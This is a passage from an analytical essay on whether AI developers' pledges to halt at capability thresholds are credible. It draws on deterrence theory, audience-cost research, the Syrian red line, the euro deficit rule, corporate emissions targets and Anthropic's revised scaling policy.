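With Selten's payoffs, a business stays out if it thinks the chance of a price war is above one half. In the last town, only a committed chain would fight, so the business must think the chance that the chain is committed is above one half. With two towns left, an ordinary chain might also fight, to scare off the last business. This makes a price war more likely, so the business stays out even if it thinks the chance that the chain is committed is just over one quarter. This threshold halves with each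 additional town, and with seven towns left it is 1 in 128.

If the businesses initially think there is a 1 percent chance that the chain is committed, the first 14 stay out. An ordinary chain earns 70 from those towns without fighting. Businesses start to enter in the fifteenth town. If the chain ever shares a market, it reveals that it is ordinary, and every later business enters.

A developer that expects to pass several capability thresholds has a reason to halt at the early ones to build a good record, even if it doesn't intend to halt at the last. That record would then be weak evidence that it will halt at the threshold that matters most, though a single breach would be strong evidence that it won't.

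Backward induction also requires everyone to know which round is the last. Nobody knows how many thresholds a developer will face, which should help reputation work. But, as in the repeated race to AGI, a developer that expects one model to give it a permanent lead may treat that model's threshold as the last.

### What the devices require

For every device, the relevant people must be able to observe both the trigger and whether the response followed. Schelling gave the example of the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the programme of aid to Europe after the Second World War. In 1950 it announced that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. But it hadn't fixed the base figures, so nobody could have checked later whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the threat was hard to believe.

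Vague triggers also make a threat easier to abandon. Once a threat has failed to deter, neither side wants to see it carried out, so if the limit is unclear, both gain by agreeing that nobody has crossed it. A government and a developer could easily be in this position after a borderline test result. Between states, the problem may arise even earlier, when the threat is made. Lonergan doubts that a state could clearly threaten a rival over superintelligent AI when it can't define reliable signs that the rival is about to build it.

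Devices that rely on reputation also need an audience that can punish a breach. The audience has to learn what the actor promised and what it did, so the device fails if either is kept secret. It also has to recognise a breach. Schelling described how an actor can prevent this by showing that a word like "productivity" has several meanings. For a developer, the audience might be its customers and staff. A customer with no good alternative supplier, or an employee whose shares depend on the next release, may disapprove of a broken promise and still do nothing. A burned bridge avoids this problem because the enemy is the only audience it needs.

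Finally, the actor must be unable to undo the device, and even a binding contract may not ensure this. In the case of the house buyer's bet, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel it, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The third party would do well to accept, and the buyer would then have no excuse for refusing a higher price. Schelling suggested betting with many people, since the seller would find it costly to negotiate with all of them.

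Whether a promise to halt is believable depends heavily on who can enforce the penalty for breaking it. If a developer owes the penalty to investors who also profit from its next model, those investors may waive it when it is needed. Someone who gains nothing from the model would be a safer choice, and laws and company structures can try to give such a person the right to enforce the penalty.

### The price of rigidity

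A device strong enough to make an actor keep a good promise can also make it keep a bad one. Suppose the leader in the earlier example learns that the territory is worth only 5. Without the announcement, the leader would concede and lose 5. With an audience cost of 15, the leader would still concede but lose 20. With an audience cost of 30, the leader would lose 35 by conceding and 30 by fighting, and so would fight over territory worth only 5.

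The American commitment to Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast, was partly of this kind. Schelling thought that the United States might have preferred it if the Communists had taken the island in 1949. By 1958, however, its relations with China were at stake, and it saw no graceful way to withdraw.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments understand this danger so well that they avoid tying their hands at all. He examines five devices that writers on the Cold War have described since Schelling:

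- creating a risk of accidental escalation
- signing alliances and making verbal commitments
- stationing small forces abroad as tripwires
- having a leader who is mad or pretends to be
- giving computers the power to start a war

Reiter argues that states keep their commitments flexible because being dragged into the wrong war would be so damaging, especially in a nuclear age. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues more broadly that Schelling's approach to bargaining replaces political insight with technical fixes and military power.

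Reiter's argument is about what states choose to do, and it leaves open whether tying their hands would work. If he is right, though, the actors that most need to bind themselves may be the least willing to do so. A company would have a similar reason to keep its options open.

The comparison with war probably overstates the harm of a mistaken halt. A developer that stops because of a badly chosen threshold can start again, while nobody can undo a nuclear war. So the public might reasonably want a developer to be more tightly bound than any government would want to be about going to war. The developer will disagree if its rivals use the halt to gain a lead it can't close.

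### Escape clauses

An escape clause can reduce the harm a rigid commitment does by stating in advance when the actor may stop complying. METR's exception for a developer whose rivals pose an unacceptable risk is an example. But people who see a way out will expect the actor to use it. Schelling's example was the Berlin Wall. The West had committed itself precisely to defending its own sectors of the city, but only vaguely to defending the city as a whole. When the Wall went up, the West interpreted its obligation leniently, as the Soviets had probably expected.

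In the earlier example, fighting costs the leader 30, conceding costs 20, and the audience cost is 15. Suppose the leader's promise contains an escape clause that doesn't apply to the present case, but the audience would accept it as an excuse with probability s. The expected audience cost is then 15(1 − s). The leader keeps the promise only if this exceeds 10, the extra cost of fighting, so s must be below one third. An escape clause can therefore make the promise unbelievable even if the audience would probably reject a false excuse.

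An escape clause with a price might work better. Suppose the leader may openly withdraw the threat by paying 12. If the territory is worth defending, withdrawing costs 20 + 12 = 32, so the leader fights. If the territory turns out to be nearly worthless, withdrawing costs 5 + 12 = 17, so the leader withdraws. Nobody else has to judge which case it is. An audience cost of 15 would lead to the same decisions, but one of 30 would force the leader to fight even over the nearly worthless territory, so the largest breach cost isn't necessarily the best.

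The admission that METR's exception requires is a penalty of this kind. But such a penalty is the same whether a threshold was badly chosen or has merely become expensive to respect. Suppose the leader would still lose 20 by conceding but would now lose 60 by fighting. The leader will accept the penalty of 12 and withdraw, although the territory matters as much as it ever did. A developer whose revenue has grown likewise has more to lose by halting, so the penalty for backing out, like those that Alaga and Schuett proposed, would have to grow with revenue.

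A developer could also keep the right to change any threshold but let changes take effect only after a delay of, say, a year. This would make escape hard "on short notice", which Schelling saw as the purpose of a public commitment. The developer could still correct its mistakes, but the old threshold would still apply to a model it had already finished. The delay would do less to restrain a developer that can forecast its models' abilities, since it could announce the change before the model exists.

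## What happens when an announced threat or target is not carried out?

Much of the evidence on whether leaders lose public support for making empty threats comes from surveys about hypothetical crises. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, designed the standard experiment. Respondents read that one country had invaded another. Some read that the American president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president threatened to push the invader back but did nothing when the invasion continued. Because the United States stayed out either way, a difference in approval of the president should reflect the broken threat. Tomz found lower approval after the broken threat under a wide range of conditions, and the gap grew the further the president escalated before backing down.

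Promising to hold back and then going ahead, as a developer might, is slightly different from failing to carry out a threat. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, tested the equivalent case of a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then sends troops. They surveyed 2,226 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some respondents also read that the president had changed course because of new information about the national interest, and that military experts agreed with the change. The table gives the percentage of respondents who approved of how the president handled the crisis.

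| What the president said | Kept to it | Changed course | Changed course, citing new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would send troops | 53 | 29 | 65 |
| Would stay out | 51 | 41 | 51 |

Levy and colleagues compared approval of presidents who took the same action in the end. Among presidents who stayed out, an earlier threat to intervene reduced approval by 22 points, compared with 16 in Tomz's study. Among those who sent troops, an earlier promise to stay out reduced approval by 12 points.

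Each row compares keeping a commitment with breaking it. A president who has threatened to send troops loses 24 points by backing down without an excuse but gains 12 by backing down with one. A president who has promised to stay out loses 10 points by breaking the promise without an excuse and none by breaking it with one.

In a follow-up survey, new intelligence and expert agreement each reduced, on its own, the penalty a president faced for not carrying out a threat. This is discouraging for pledges to halt, because a developer that wants to continue will usually have some new information to cite, such as a rival's progress. However, the respondents had no reason to doubt the president's information, and people may be more suspicious of a company's.

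Levy and colleagues offer a possible reason why respondents objected less when the promise to stay out was broken. The threat specified what would trigger it, while the promise had no conditions, so respondents may have understood it to mean "at this time". They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a developer would face more disapproval for ignoring a precise capability threshold than for abandoning a general assurance that it would be careful.

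### Consistency and policy

A president who makes a threat and backs down may lose support for having made the threat at all. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separated this "belligerence cost" from the penalty for inconsistency. They concluded that the usual experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two penalties depends on who the leader's supporters are. In Levy and colleagues' data, presidents who threatened force and used it were about as popular as those who stayed out. This shows little sign of a belligerence cost, though approval of the intervention may have offset some respondents' dislike of the threat.

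Even when people object to inconsistency, they may not be worried about their country's reputation. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argues that survey respondents dislike inconsistent politicians whatever the subject, and that judgements of competence matter more than reputation. Levy and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their follow-up questions, worries about whether other countries would believe future American promises explained more of the punishment than judgements of competence did.

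Respondents' views of the policy can also outweigh the broken promise. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin's (2012) survey experiment on trade agreements, people who already favoured or opposed free trade reacted little to learning that their leader had broken an agreement. Only those without an opinion reacted much. In *Trade Rage*, another survey experiment, a president threatened tariffs and then backed down. Americans disapproved of the threat but generally supported backing down, apparently because they didn't want to pay for the tariffs.

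A developer's audience probably resembles the one in the tariff experiment more than the one in Tomz's, because the developer's customers, employees and investors would all lose something in a halt.

These approval figures don't show whether a penalty is large enough to change a decision. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) pointed out that Tomz had shown that audience costs exist but had not compared them with the political cost of going to war. They therefore measured approval at every outcome of a crisis, including war. For developers, the breach cost would have to be compared with the cost of halting, and a public survey can measure only part of the breach cost.

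### Threats in real crises

Leaders in real crises rarely make the clear threats that survey respondents read about. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states. They looked closely at the crises where audience costs seemed most likely and found hardly any. Leaders preferred to keep their options open, and spoke of unspecified "grave consequences". When they backed down, they could say that the opponent's action wasn't the kind they had meant, or that a milder response had already fulfilled the threat.

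The Suez crisis of 1956 was the clearest exception. After Egypt nationalised the canal, Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade. Britain and France then gave Israel and Egypt 12 hours to withdraw from the canal, demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it, and threatened to intervene with whatever force was necessary if either refused. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed its airfields and landed a small force, but declared a ceasefire within about a week, after the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars.

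The British public had disliked an ultimatum from the start, by 49 percent to 34. A few days after the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the situation. Eden resigned in January 1957, mainly because of his health according to Snyder and Borghard, though some hawkish members of his party may have pushed him to. His party won a larger majority in 1959. In France, satisfaction with Prime Minister Guy Mollet rose from 29 percent before the crisis to 39 percent the following March.

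President Carter's handling of the Iran hostage crisis of 1979–81 hurt him politically, but Snyder and Borghard don't think inconsistency was the reason. By January 1980, 58 percent of Americans thought he should have taken stronger action. He threatened military action only in April, partly because the public had become impatient. Voters who thought him weak would probably have punished him even if he had never made a threat.

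Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a leader threatened force, failed to use it, and was punished for that by a public that had opposed using it. If people judge AI developers the same way, a pledge to halt adds little to the penalty for continuing. People who want the company to stop would be angry whether or not it had promised to, and people who want the new model would forgive the broken promise.

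Audience costs could be important even if the penalties are seldom visible, because leaders may avoid making threats they would be punished for abandoning. To allow for this, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, built a model of repeated crises in which each country has its own audience cost. They chose the costs that best reproduced the actual pattern of threats, retreats and fights. This gave estimates for 125 countries, and in the model the costs act as a commitment device. But the estimates depend on leaders behaving roughly as the model assumes, which is part of what Snyder and Borghard dispute.

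Snyder and Borghard also studied only threats made during a crisis. A frontier safety framework is a promise made long before the developer reaches the threshold, often in much more detail than a diplomatic warning. It should therefore be easier to catch a developer breaking that promise, provided the developer hasn't rewritten it in the meantime.

Even when a breach is detected, Weeks's account of audience costs requires that domestic groups be able and willing to act together against the leader, that they dislike backing down, and that outsiders be able to see that they might punish it. Weeks used these conditions to show that some authoritarian leaders face audience costs too, since a small group of powerful supporters can be better placed to punish a leader than millions of voters. A company's senior researchers might be such a group, because they can threaten to leave together and competitors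 would hire them. But that doesn't mean they would object to continuing development.

### Does backing down damage later threats?

A broken promise could also make its maker's next promise harder to believe, though Daryl Press disputed this in his 2005 book *Calculating Credibility*. He examined how German leaders judged Britain and France before the Second World War, and how American and British officials judged Soviet threats over Berlin and Cuba. In his reading, they looked mainly at whether the opponent had the power to carry out the threat and enough at stake to want to. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the West over Berlin and let them pass. Western officials still took his threats seriously because Soviet nuclear forces were growing.

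Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reached a different conclusion in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), a statistical study of disputes between countries. They found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. They argued that historians of crises can easily miss this effect because challengers consider reputation when choosing whom to challenge, so the countries with the most fearsome reputations mostly avoid crises.

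The two findings are partly compatible, because Press studied crises already under way and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied how disputes begin. But weakness may lead a country both to back down and to attract challenges, and statistical controls can't fully rule this out.

Experiments suggest that people use both kinds of evidence. In *How do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo varied many features of two countries in a dispute and asked which was more likely to stand firm. Ordinary citizens gave considerable weight to capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions. They also thought democracies less resolute than autocracies, which counts against the claim that open political competition makes democratic threats more believable.

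If Press is right, a developer's record is a poor guide to whether it will halt, and outsiders should look at how much it would lose by halting and how close its rivals are. Breaking a pledge would also do little harm to the developer's credibility, because nobody sensible was relying on its record. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's result gives more hope that reputation can restrain a developer, but in their data, countries that look weak are penalized by opponents who take advantage of them. Breaking a pledge to halt doesn't show that a developer is easy to push around. Regulators and others it has disappointed can respond only by trusting it less and, if they have the power, imposing rules.

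### The Syrian red line

Many people treat President Obama's red line over Syria as the standard example of a threat that failed. On 20 August 2012, during the Syrian civil war, he told reporters that Bashar al-Assad's government would cross a red line if it began moving or using large amounts of chemical weapons. He said this would change his calculations, but he didn't specify what he would do.

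By June 2013, the American government had concluded that Assad's forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale. It responded by promising military support to the opposition. On 21 August, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The United States put the death toll at 1,429, though other counts were much lower.

Obama prepared to launch air strikes. On 29 August, the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against taking part. Two days later, Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for approval. He seemed likely to lose the vote in Congress.

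On 9 September, John Kerry, the secretary of state, said in answer to a question that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons. Russia, Assad's ally, took up the idea the same day, and Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote. On 14 September, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove the weapons, and Syria joined the treaty that bans them. By June 2014, Syria had given up all the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared.

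Critics, including Leon Panetta, who was defence secretary when Obama drew the line, argued that the failure to strike damaged American credibility. Some linked it to Russia's annexation of Crimea the following year. That link is hard to establish, and on Press's account Russia would have paid more attention to the military balance in Crimea and to how little the United States had at stake there. Obama said in 2016 that he was proud of his decision. His defenders point out that the prospect of a strike had made Assad give up weapons that a strike would probably not have destroyed.

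The threat failed to deter Assad from using chemical weapons, but it partly worked as compellence. Syria hadn't declared everything, and in April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. This time the United States, under President Trump, fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base.

Voters didn't punish Obama for failing to strike. In Pew Research Center polls, 63 percent of Americans opposed air strikes shortly before the agreement, and 67 percent approved of his decision to delay them and pursue diplomacy. Snyder and Borghard would have predicted this response from a public that opposed using force.

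A developer might similarly offer a substitute for the promised halt, such as a new safeguard. The substitute could be worth more than the halt, just as Obama's defenders believe the disarmament agreement was worth more than a strike, so a missed halt isn't always a failure. But Assad agreed to disarm because he thought an attack was possible. A developer that has already decided to continue faces no such pressure to offer a substitute of equal value.

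Obama also asked for approval only after the line had been crossed, when everyone voting could see the downsides of acting. A chief executive who needs the board's consent to halt would face the same problem. The board could avoid it by authorising the halt when the company adopts its policy and requiring a new vote to continue development.

### The euro area's deficit rule

Euro area governments set themselves a much clearer rule than Obama's red line. Under the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, a government should keep its yearly budget deficit within 3 percent of national income. If it exceeded the limit, the other governments could demand corrections and eventually impose a fine of up to 0.5 percent of national income. Germany had pressed hardest for the penalties, mainly because it worried about other countries' borrowing.

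By 2003, Germany and France were over the deficit limit. The European Commission, which monitors the rule, recommended moving them to the last stage before sanctions. That required a qualified majority of the euro area's finance ministers, and each of the two governments could vote on the other's case but not on its own. On 25 November, the ministers failed to reach that majority and suspended the procedure in exchange for promises to reduce the deficits.

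The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice. In July 2004, the court annulled the suspension but didn't order the ministers to adopt the measures they had voted down. The following year, the governments rewrote the pact with more exceptions and longer deadlines, and neither France nor Germany paid a fine.

In this case, the threshold was a number, an outside body reported the breach, and the penalty was written down in advance. Enforcement still failed because it depended on governments that might soon need leniency themselves. Under an agreement that AI developers enforce on one another, those voting on a rival's halt would have similar reasons to be lenient if each expected to reach the same threshold within months.

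On the other hand, the rule may not have deserved strict enforcement. Cutting a deficit can make a weak economy weaker, and Romano Prodi, then president of the Commission, had called the pact "stupid" in 2002 because it was so rigid. The ministers could therefore give defensible economic reasons for a decision that also suited them politically. A developer that wants to ignore a badly chosen capability threshold will also be able to give defensible reasons for doing so.

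### Corporate emissions targets

A company's promise about its own pollution is probably the closest parallel to a developer's pledge. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, Nature Climate Change, 2025) tracked 1,041 companies with emissions targets due in 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets, 88 missed them, and the other 320, or 31 percent, stopped reporting on them.

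Jiang and colleagues found press coverage of the failure for only three of the 88 companies. Among companies whose targets had failed or disappeared, they found no significant change in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. But when companies first announced the targets, the tone of their media coverage and their environmental ratings had improved.

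A company could therefore benefit from a promise as soon as it made it, and face almost no consequences for breaking it. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press because the public otherwise cannot reliably learn how a leader's policy turned out. In the emissions case, the press was free but hardly reported the failures.

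About 61 percent of the companies met their targets even though failure carried so little penalty. Many presumably chose targets they expected to meet anyway, and the pandemic reduced emissions in 2020. The result is weak evidence of how companies behave when keeping a promise means giving up their most valuable product.

Journalists follow the few leading AI developers far more closely than a thousand companies' emissions reports, so they would probably notice if a developer openly broke a pledge to halt, but they might miss a quieter change. Unlike an emissions target, a capability threshold has no due date on which anyone could check it, and a developer could remove it from a long policy document before any of its models reached it.

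## Where does the comparison with threats between states fail?

In the Syrian case, Obama set the limit, Assad crossed it, and American missiles would have hit Assad's forces. A developer that promises to halt sets a limit for itself, reaches it through its own work, and loses money by stopping. This difference changes much of what deterrence theory would predict, but it doesn't always make the promise less believable, because a developer may have better reasons to halt than a government has to retaliate.

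### A promise that falls due

If a state's deterrent threat works, the state never has to carry it out. A developer that commits to halt at a capability threshold can't count on avoiding that threshold, because its business is to make its models more capable. Unless its research stalls, it will reach the threshold, and it must then halt if the required safeguards aren't ready.

The difference between threats and promises affects how large a commitment should be. Schelling pointed out that an excessive threat usually does no harm if it works, since nobody has to carry it out. Someone who makes an excessive promise has to keep all of it. A government that threatens a fine ten times larger than necessary loses nothing if the company complies. A developer that promises to halt for a year, when three months would have been enough to install the safeguards, loses nine months of work.

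A pledge can also succeed without a halt, if it gets the developer to build the safeguards in time. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that this had been a main purpose from the start and that a voluntary pause had never been one. He thought such a policy could work because a company that has publicly linked a standard to safety will try hard to avoid the embarrassment of falling short, even if nobody regards the commitment as ironclad.

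A simple example supports him up to a point. Suppose a developer has promised to halt if it reaches a capability threshold without safeguards, and would lose a net 20 by halting and 8 by breaking the promise. It won't halt, but it should be willing to spend up to 8 on safeguards beforehand to avoid the loss from breaking its promise. If they cost 5, it builds them, and the pledge has protected the public even though the promise to halt was never credible. If they cost 15, it does without them and breaks the promise.

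Anthropic's policy seems to have helped with one level of safeguards but not the next. Karnofsky credits it with making the company's models much harder to trick into helping novices with chemical and biological weapons, which required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. The next level was generally understood to include protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down about as much. By his account, the earlier urgency disappeared. He had helped to inspire the policy and then to replace it, so others might describe what happened differently. But it makes sense that a pledge would help most with safeguards a developer can put in place without halting,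 and least where only a halt would protect anyone.

### The company as its own judge

A government that threatens another usually wants to know whether the other has crossed its line, whereas a company that commits to halt at a threshold has no commercial reason to find that its own model has crossed it. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund also describe an incentive not to declare that a model had reached the higher thresholds.

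Like AI developers, governments that regret a threat may prefer not to notice that a line has been crossed. But victims, journalists and other governments could all report the rockets that hit Ghouta, whereas the evidence that a model has passed a threshold may exist only on the developer's servers.

A penalty that a company imposes on itself can make its risk assessments less reliable. Karnofsky expects a developer to describe risks more honestly when what it writes can't force it to halt. That is plausible, but the public then gets more honest reports with no commitment to halt. Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk while justifying release would cause the same reaction as a broken pause commitment.

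### Rivals who gain from a halt

Retaliation is meant to hurt the offender, but a halt helps the developer's rivals, including the careless ones. Anthropic wrote in its new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Karnofsky added that some companies close behind, which he didn't name, would see a pause as an opportunity and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. An earlier post, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, expressed less certainty that a one-sided halt would backfire, describing the effects of a Western pause on large training runs, with chip development continuing, as "more ambiguous" than those of a global pause.

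How much rivals gain from a developer's pause depends on how far behind they are. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes "burning a lead", where a developer slows down without falling behind, from "dropping out of the race". Only a developer that is ahead of its rivals can do the first. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with half of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in about eight months, and one with a tenth could do so in a little over two years.

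The competitive objection is strong against a long halt but weak against a few weeks' delay by a clear leader. Even a developer that drops out can publish safety research for its rivals to use, which would partly make up for losing its influence at the frontier.

A halt could also leave rivals worse off if it alarmed governments into restraining everyone. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, for much the same reason that a state's expensive mobilisation can be credible. In February 2026, Karnofsky instead expected a pause to make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist". He accepted that a pause might be right in other circumstances, and he thought the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw. If he is right about the leader, governments are most likely to be persuaded by a halt from the leading company,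 because it has the most to lose.

### When halting protects the developer

Once deterrence has failed, a government usually gains little by retaliating, because destroying the enemy's cities doesn't restore its own. A developer that halts at a threshold acts before any catastrophe, so it may still prevent one that would harm its own leaders and staff.

In the earlier example, the developer loses 1000 in a catastrophe and 20 by halting. Under the halting inequality with no breach cost, it halts when doing so reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points.

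Suppose tests show the developer's own model to be unusually dangerous. The risk if it continues, p, rises to 5 percent, while the risk from its rivals, r, is 1 percent. Halting prevents an expected loss of 40, so the developer should halt regardless of what it has promised. Now suppose the tests show that all models of this kind are dangerous, and that the rivals are about to build them. Then r may also rise, to 4 percent, and the developer continues even though the news is worse for everyone.

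Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. The chance of extinction is 50 percent if the first country builds superintelligence in a race and 60 percent if its rival does. If the rival is racing, the first country therefore has good reason to race too. But if both slow down, the risk falls to 10 percent, so racing against a slow rival adds 40 percentage points to the risk. Carlsmith doesn't put values on the outcomes, but if extinction is worth 0 to the first country and a safe victory is worth 100, racing against a slow rival is worth 50. The country should then slow down as long as it values a safe shared outcome at more than about 56. But a rival whose leaders don't believe in the danger has no such reason to slow down, and will race whatever anyone else does.

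The developer also has to find the evidence at the threshold convincing. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Suppose a halt would prevent an expected loss of 50 if the model is as dangerous as feared, and nothing otherwise. If the developer would lose 20 by halting, it should halt only if it is more than 40 percent sure that the model is that dangerous. Many warning signs won't make it that sure, and it will then halt only if it would lose enough by breaking its commitment.

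Self-interest can also end a halt too early. The value of a halt depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk in the meantime, because postponing a risk doesn't prevent it. Carlsmith weighs that reduction against what humanity would lose by waiting if safe superintelligence could prevent ordinary deaths and other catastrophes. He roughly estimates that another year of waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point. A developer that loses 20 for each year it halts would need a reduction of 2 points, so it would resume work while the public still had good reason to want it to wait.

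### Halts that are hard to recognise

Everyone would have noticed an American strike on Syria, but it is much harder to say whether a developer has halted if it delays a release by two weeks and keeps training. In a forum discussion titled *The security conditions could trigger a pause all on their own*, one commenter objected to calling it a "pause" when a company only has to finish a list of security measures before going ahead, and reserved the word for cases where the company is unable to meet the conditions. By that definition, many of the delays that if-then commitments are likely to cause wouldn't be pauses, though a customer waiting for the model might well think they were.

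Governments also make vague threats and carry them out in part, but a developer can also rewrite its promise. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky disputes that description in his post, because he started pushing for the revision in February 2025 and it took a year of hard work. That much work is a real obstacle, but a company that expects to reach a threshold within two years has time to overcome it.

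More precise thresholds would make breaches easier to recognise, but they might measure the wrong thing. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers divided over red lines for AI that does AI research. One participant said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the more "decoupled" it is from the danger people worry about. A former researcher at a leading developer called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

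### Audiences that gain from a breach

Many of the people who could punish a developer for breaking its promise, such as its investors, staff and customers, also gain if it continues development. If staff and regulators would impose a penalty of 12 on the developer for the breach, but investors would give it a reward worth 7, the net penalty is only 5.

Voters may forgive a leader for backing away from a war, but a company's investors may be able to remove managers who insist on halting. Regulators don't share in the company's profits, though they may want their country's companies to stay ahead.

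When Anthropic dropped its pledge, a commenter on Karnofsky's post called this "the breaking of a meaningful promise" and said people had relied on it when making career decisions. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a question of trust. These critics follow AI safety closely, and some of them could discourage people from working at Anthropic, but their anger is little evidence that investors or customers would penalize the company.

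### What carries over from conflicts between states

Unclear limits invite small advances in both settings. *Salami Tactics* (2021) studies states that expand through repeated faits accomplis, in which a state changes the situation without its rival's consent and the rival must either accept the change or try to reverse it. Inkstick's *Beneath the State, Part II* gives the example of American agents who encouraged people in Baton Rouge and Mobile, which were then in Spanish West Florida, to revolt and join the United States. Spain was facing revolts across South America and could do little about it.

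According to Maass, whom Inkstick quotes, a state is most likely to use these tactics under four conditions:

- its rival would find it costly to retaliate
- its rival is unlikely to reverse the change
- the change itself costs little
- its rival has little fear of further advances

A developer that releases a series of slightly more capable models can put a regulator in much the same position, because withdrawing a model that people already depend on is expensive and unpopular.

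A clear limit doesn't fully solve this, because an actor can go right up to it or find a way around it. RAND describes how Russia, China and Iran have exploited and stretched American thresholds with measures short of war. The political scientist Altman argues, according to South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics*, that states can seize part of what they want without crossing a rival's red line. Slides from NSI (2018), an American research firm, call a clearly stated policy "no panacea" and describe tripwires, like the American garrison in West Berlin, as often preferable. Requiring AI developers to get approval before each release might work similarly, since the regulator would no longer have to reverse something that had already happened.

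Another lesson that carries over is that outsiders learn little from an untested promise. Until a developer's models reach the threshold, it keeps its promise to halt whether or not it ever intended to stop. Schelling noted that nations have bluffed, and have also made threats sincerely and then changed their minds. Outsiders therefore learn much about a developer only when keeping its promise requires a sacrifice.

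How much observers should learn about a developer from a broken promise depends on how they explain the breach. Suppose they think the developer is equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful, and that a faithful developer would break a costly promise 10 percent of the time and an unfaithful one 90 percent of the time. After one breach, they should lower the chance that it is faithful from 50 percent to 10 percent. If they instead think competition would make either kind of developer break the promise 90 percent of the time, the breach is no evidence about this developer's character, and their estimate should stay at 50 percent. They should still expect this developer and others to break their next promises if the competition is as strong.

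Karnofsky's view is close to the second explanation. He doesn't believe this kind of policy will make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own. Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasons for the change, but they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked people to recognise that he had been right to call Anthropic's policy empty. A reader in the discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said he would gladly do so once someone showed him where Yudkowsky had said it in advance. This was fair, because a prediction made before the change would be much better evidence than a cynical explanation afterwards.

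### Regulators and rival states

The comparison holds well when a regulator threatens a company, because the regulator sets the limit and punishes the company if it crosses it. If the rule covers every company, one that stops doesn't lose the market to a domestic rival. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about such rules within a country, partly because a regulator that isn't in the race can examine each company's evidence without passing its secrets to competitors. Lonergan warns that private companies may have different interests from governments, so a threat that would worry a state won't necessarily worry them.

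One of Schelling's examples suggests how a regulator with few resources might deter many companies. A gunman with six bullets holds up twenty men, who could overpower him if they all attacked. He can stop them by announcing that he will shoot whoever moves first, because nobody wants to be first. A regulator that can afford only one big court case could likewise announce that it will sue the first company to cross the threshold.

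Schelling also considered threats that are carried out by accident, like a watchdog that bites people who aren't trespassing. If tests for dangerous capabilities produce false alarms, a regulator will sometimes punish companies that have complied. An excessive penalty is then no longer harmless, so the regulator should choose the smallest one that deters.

Threats between states over AI have the same basic structure as commitments to halt at a threshold, but no neutral authority can judge whether a state has crossed the line. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such threats would require, among other things, clear limits that each side can monitor, and the ability and will to carry out the threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence through sabotage works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. Lonergan thinks states may find it easier to deter particular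 military uses of AI than its development. States have been more successful at deterring specific cyberattacks than cyberattacks in general.

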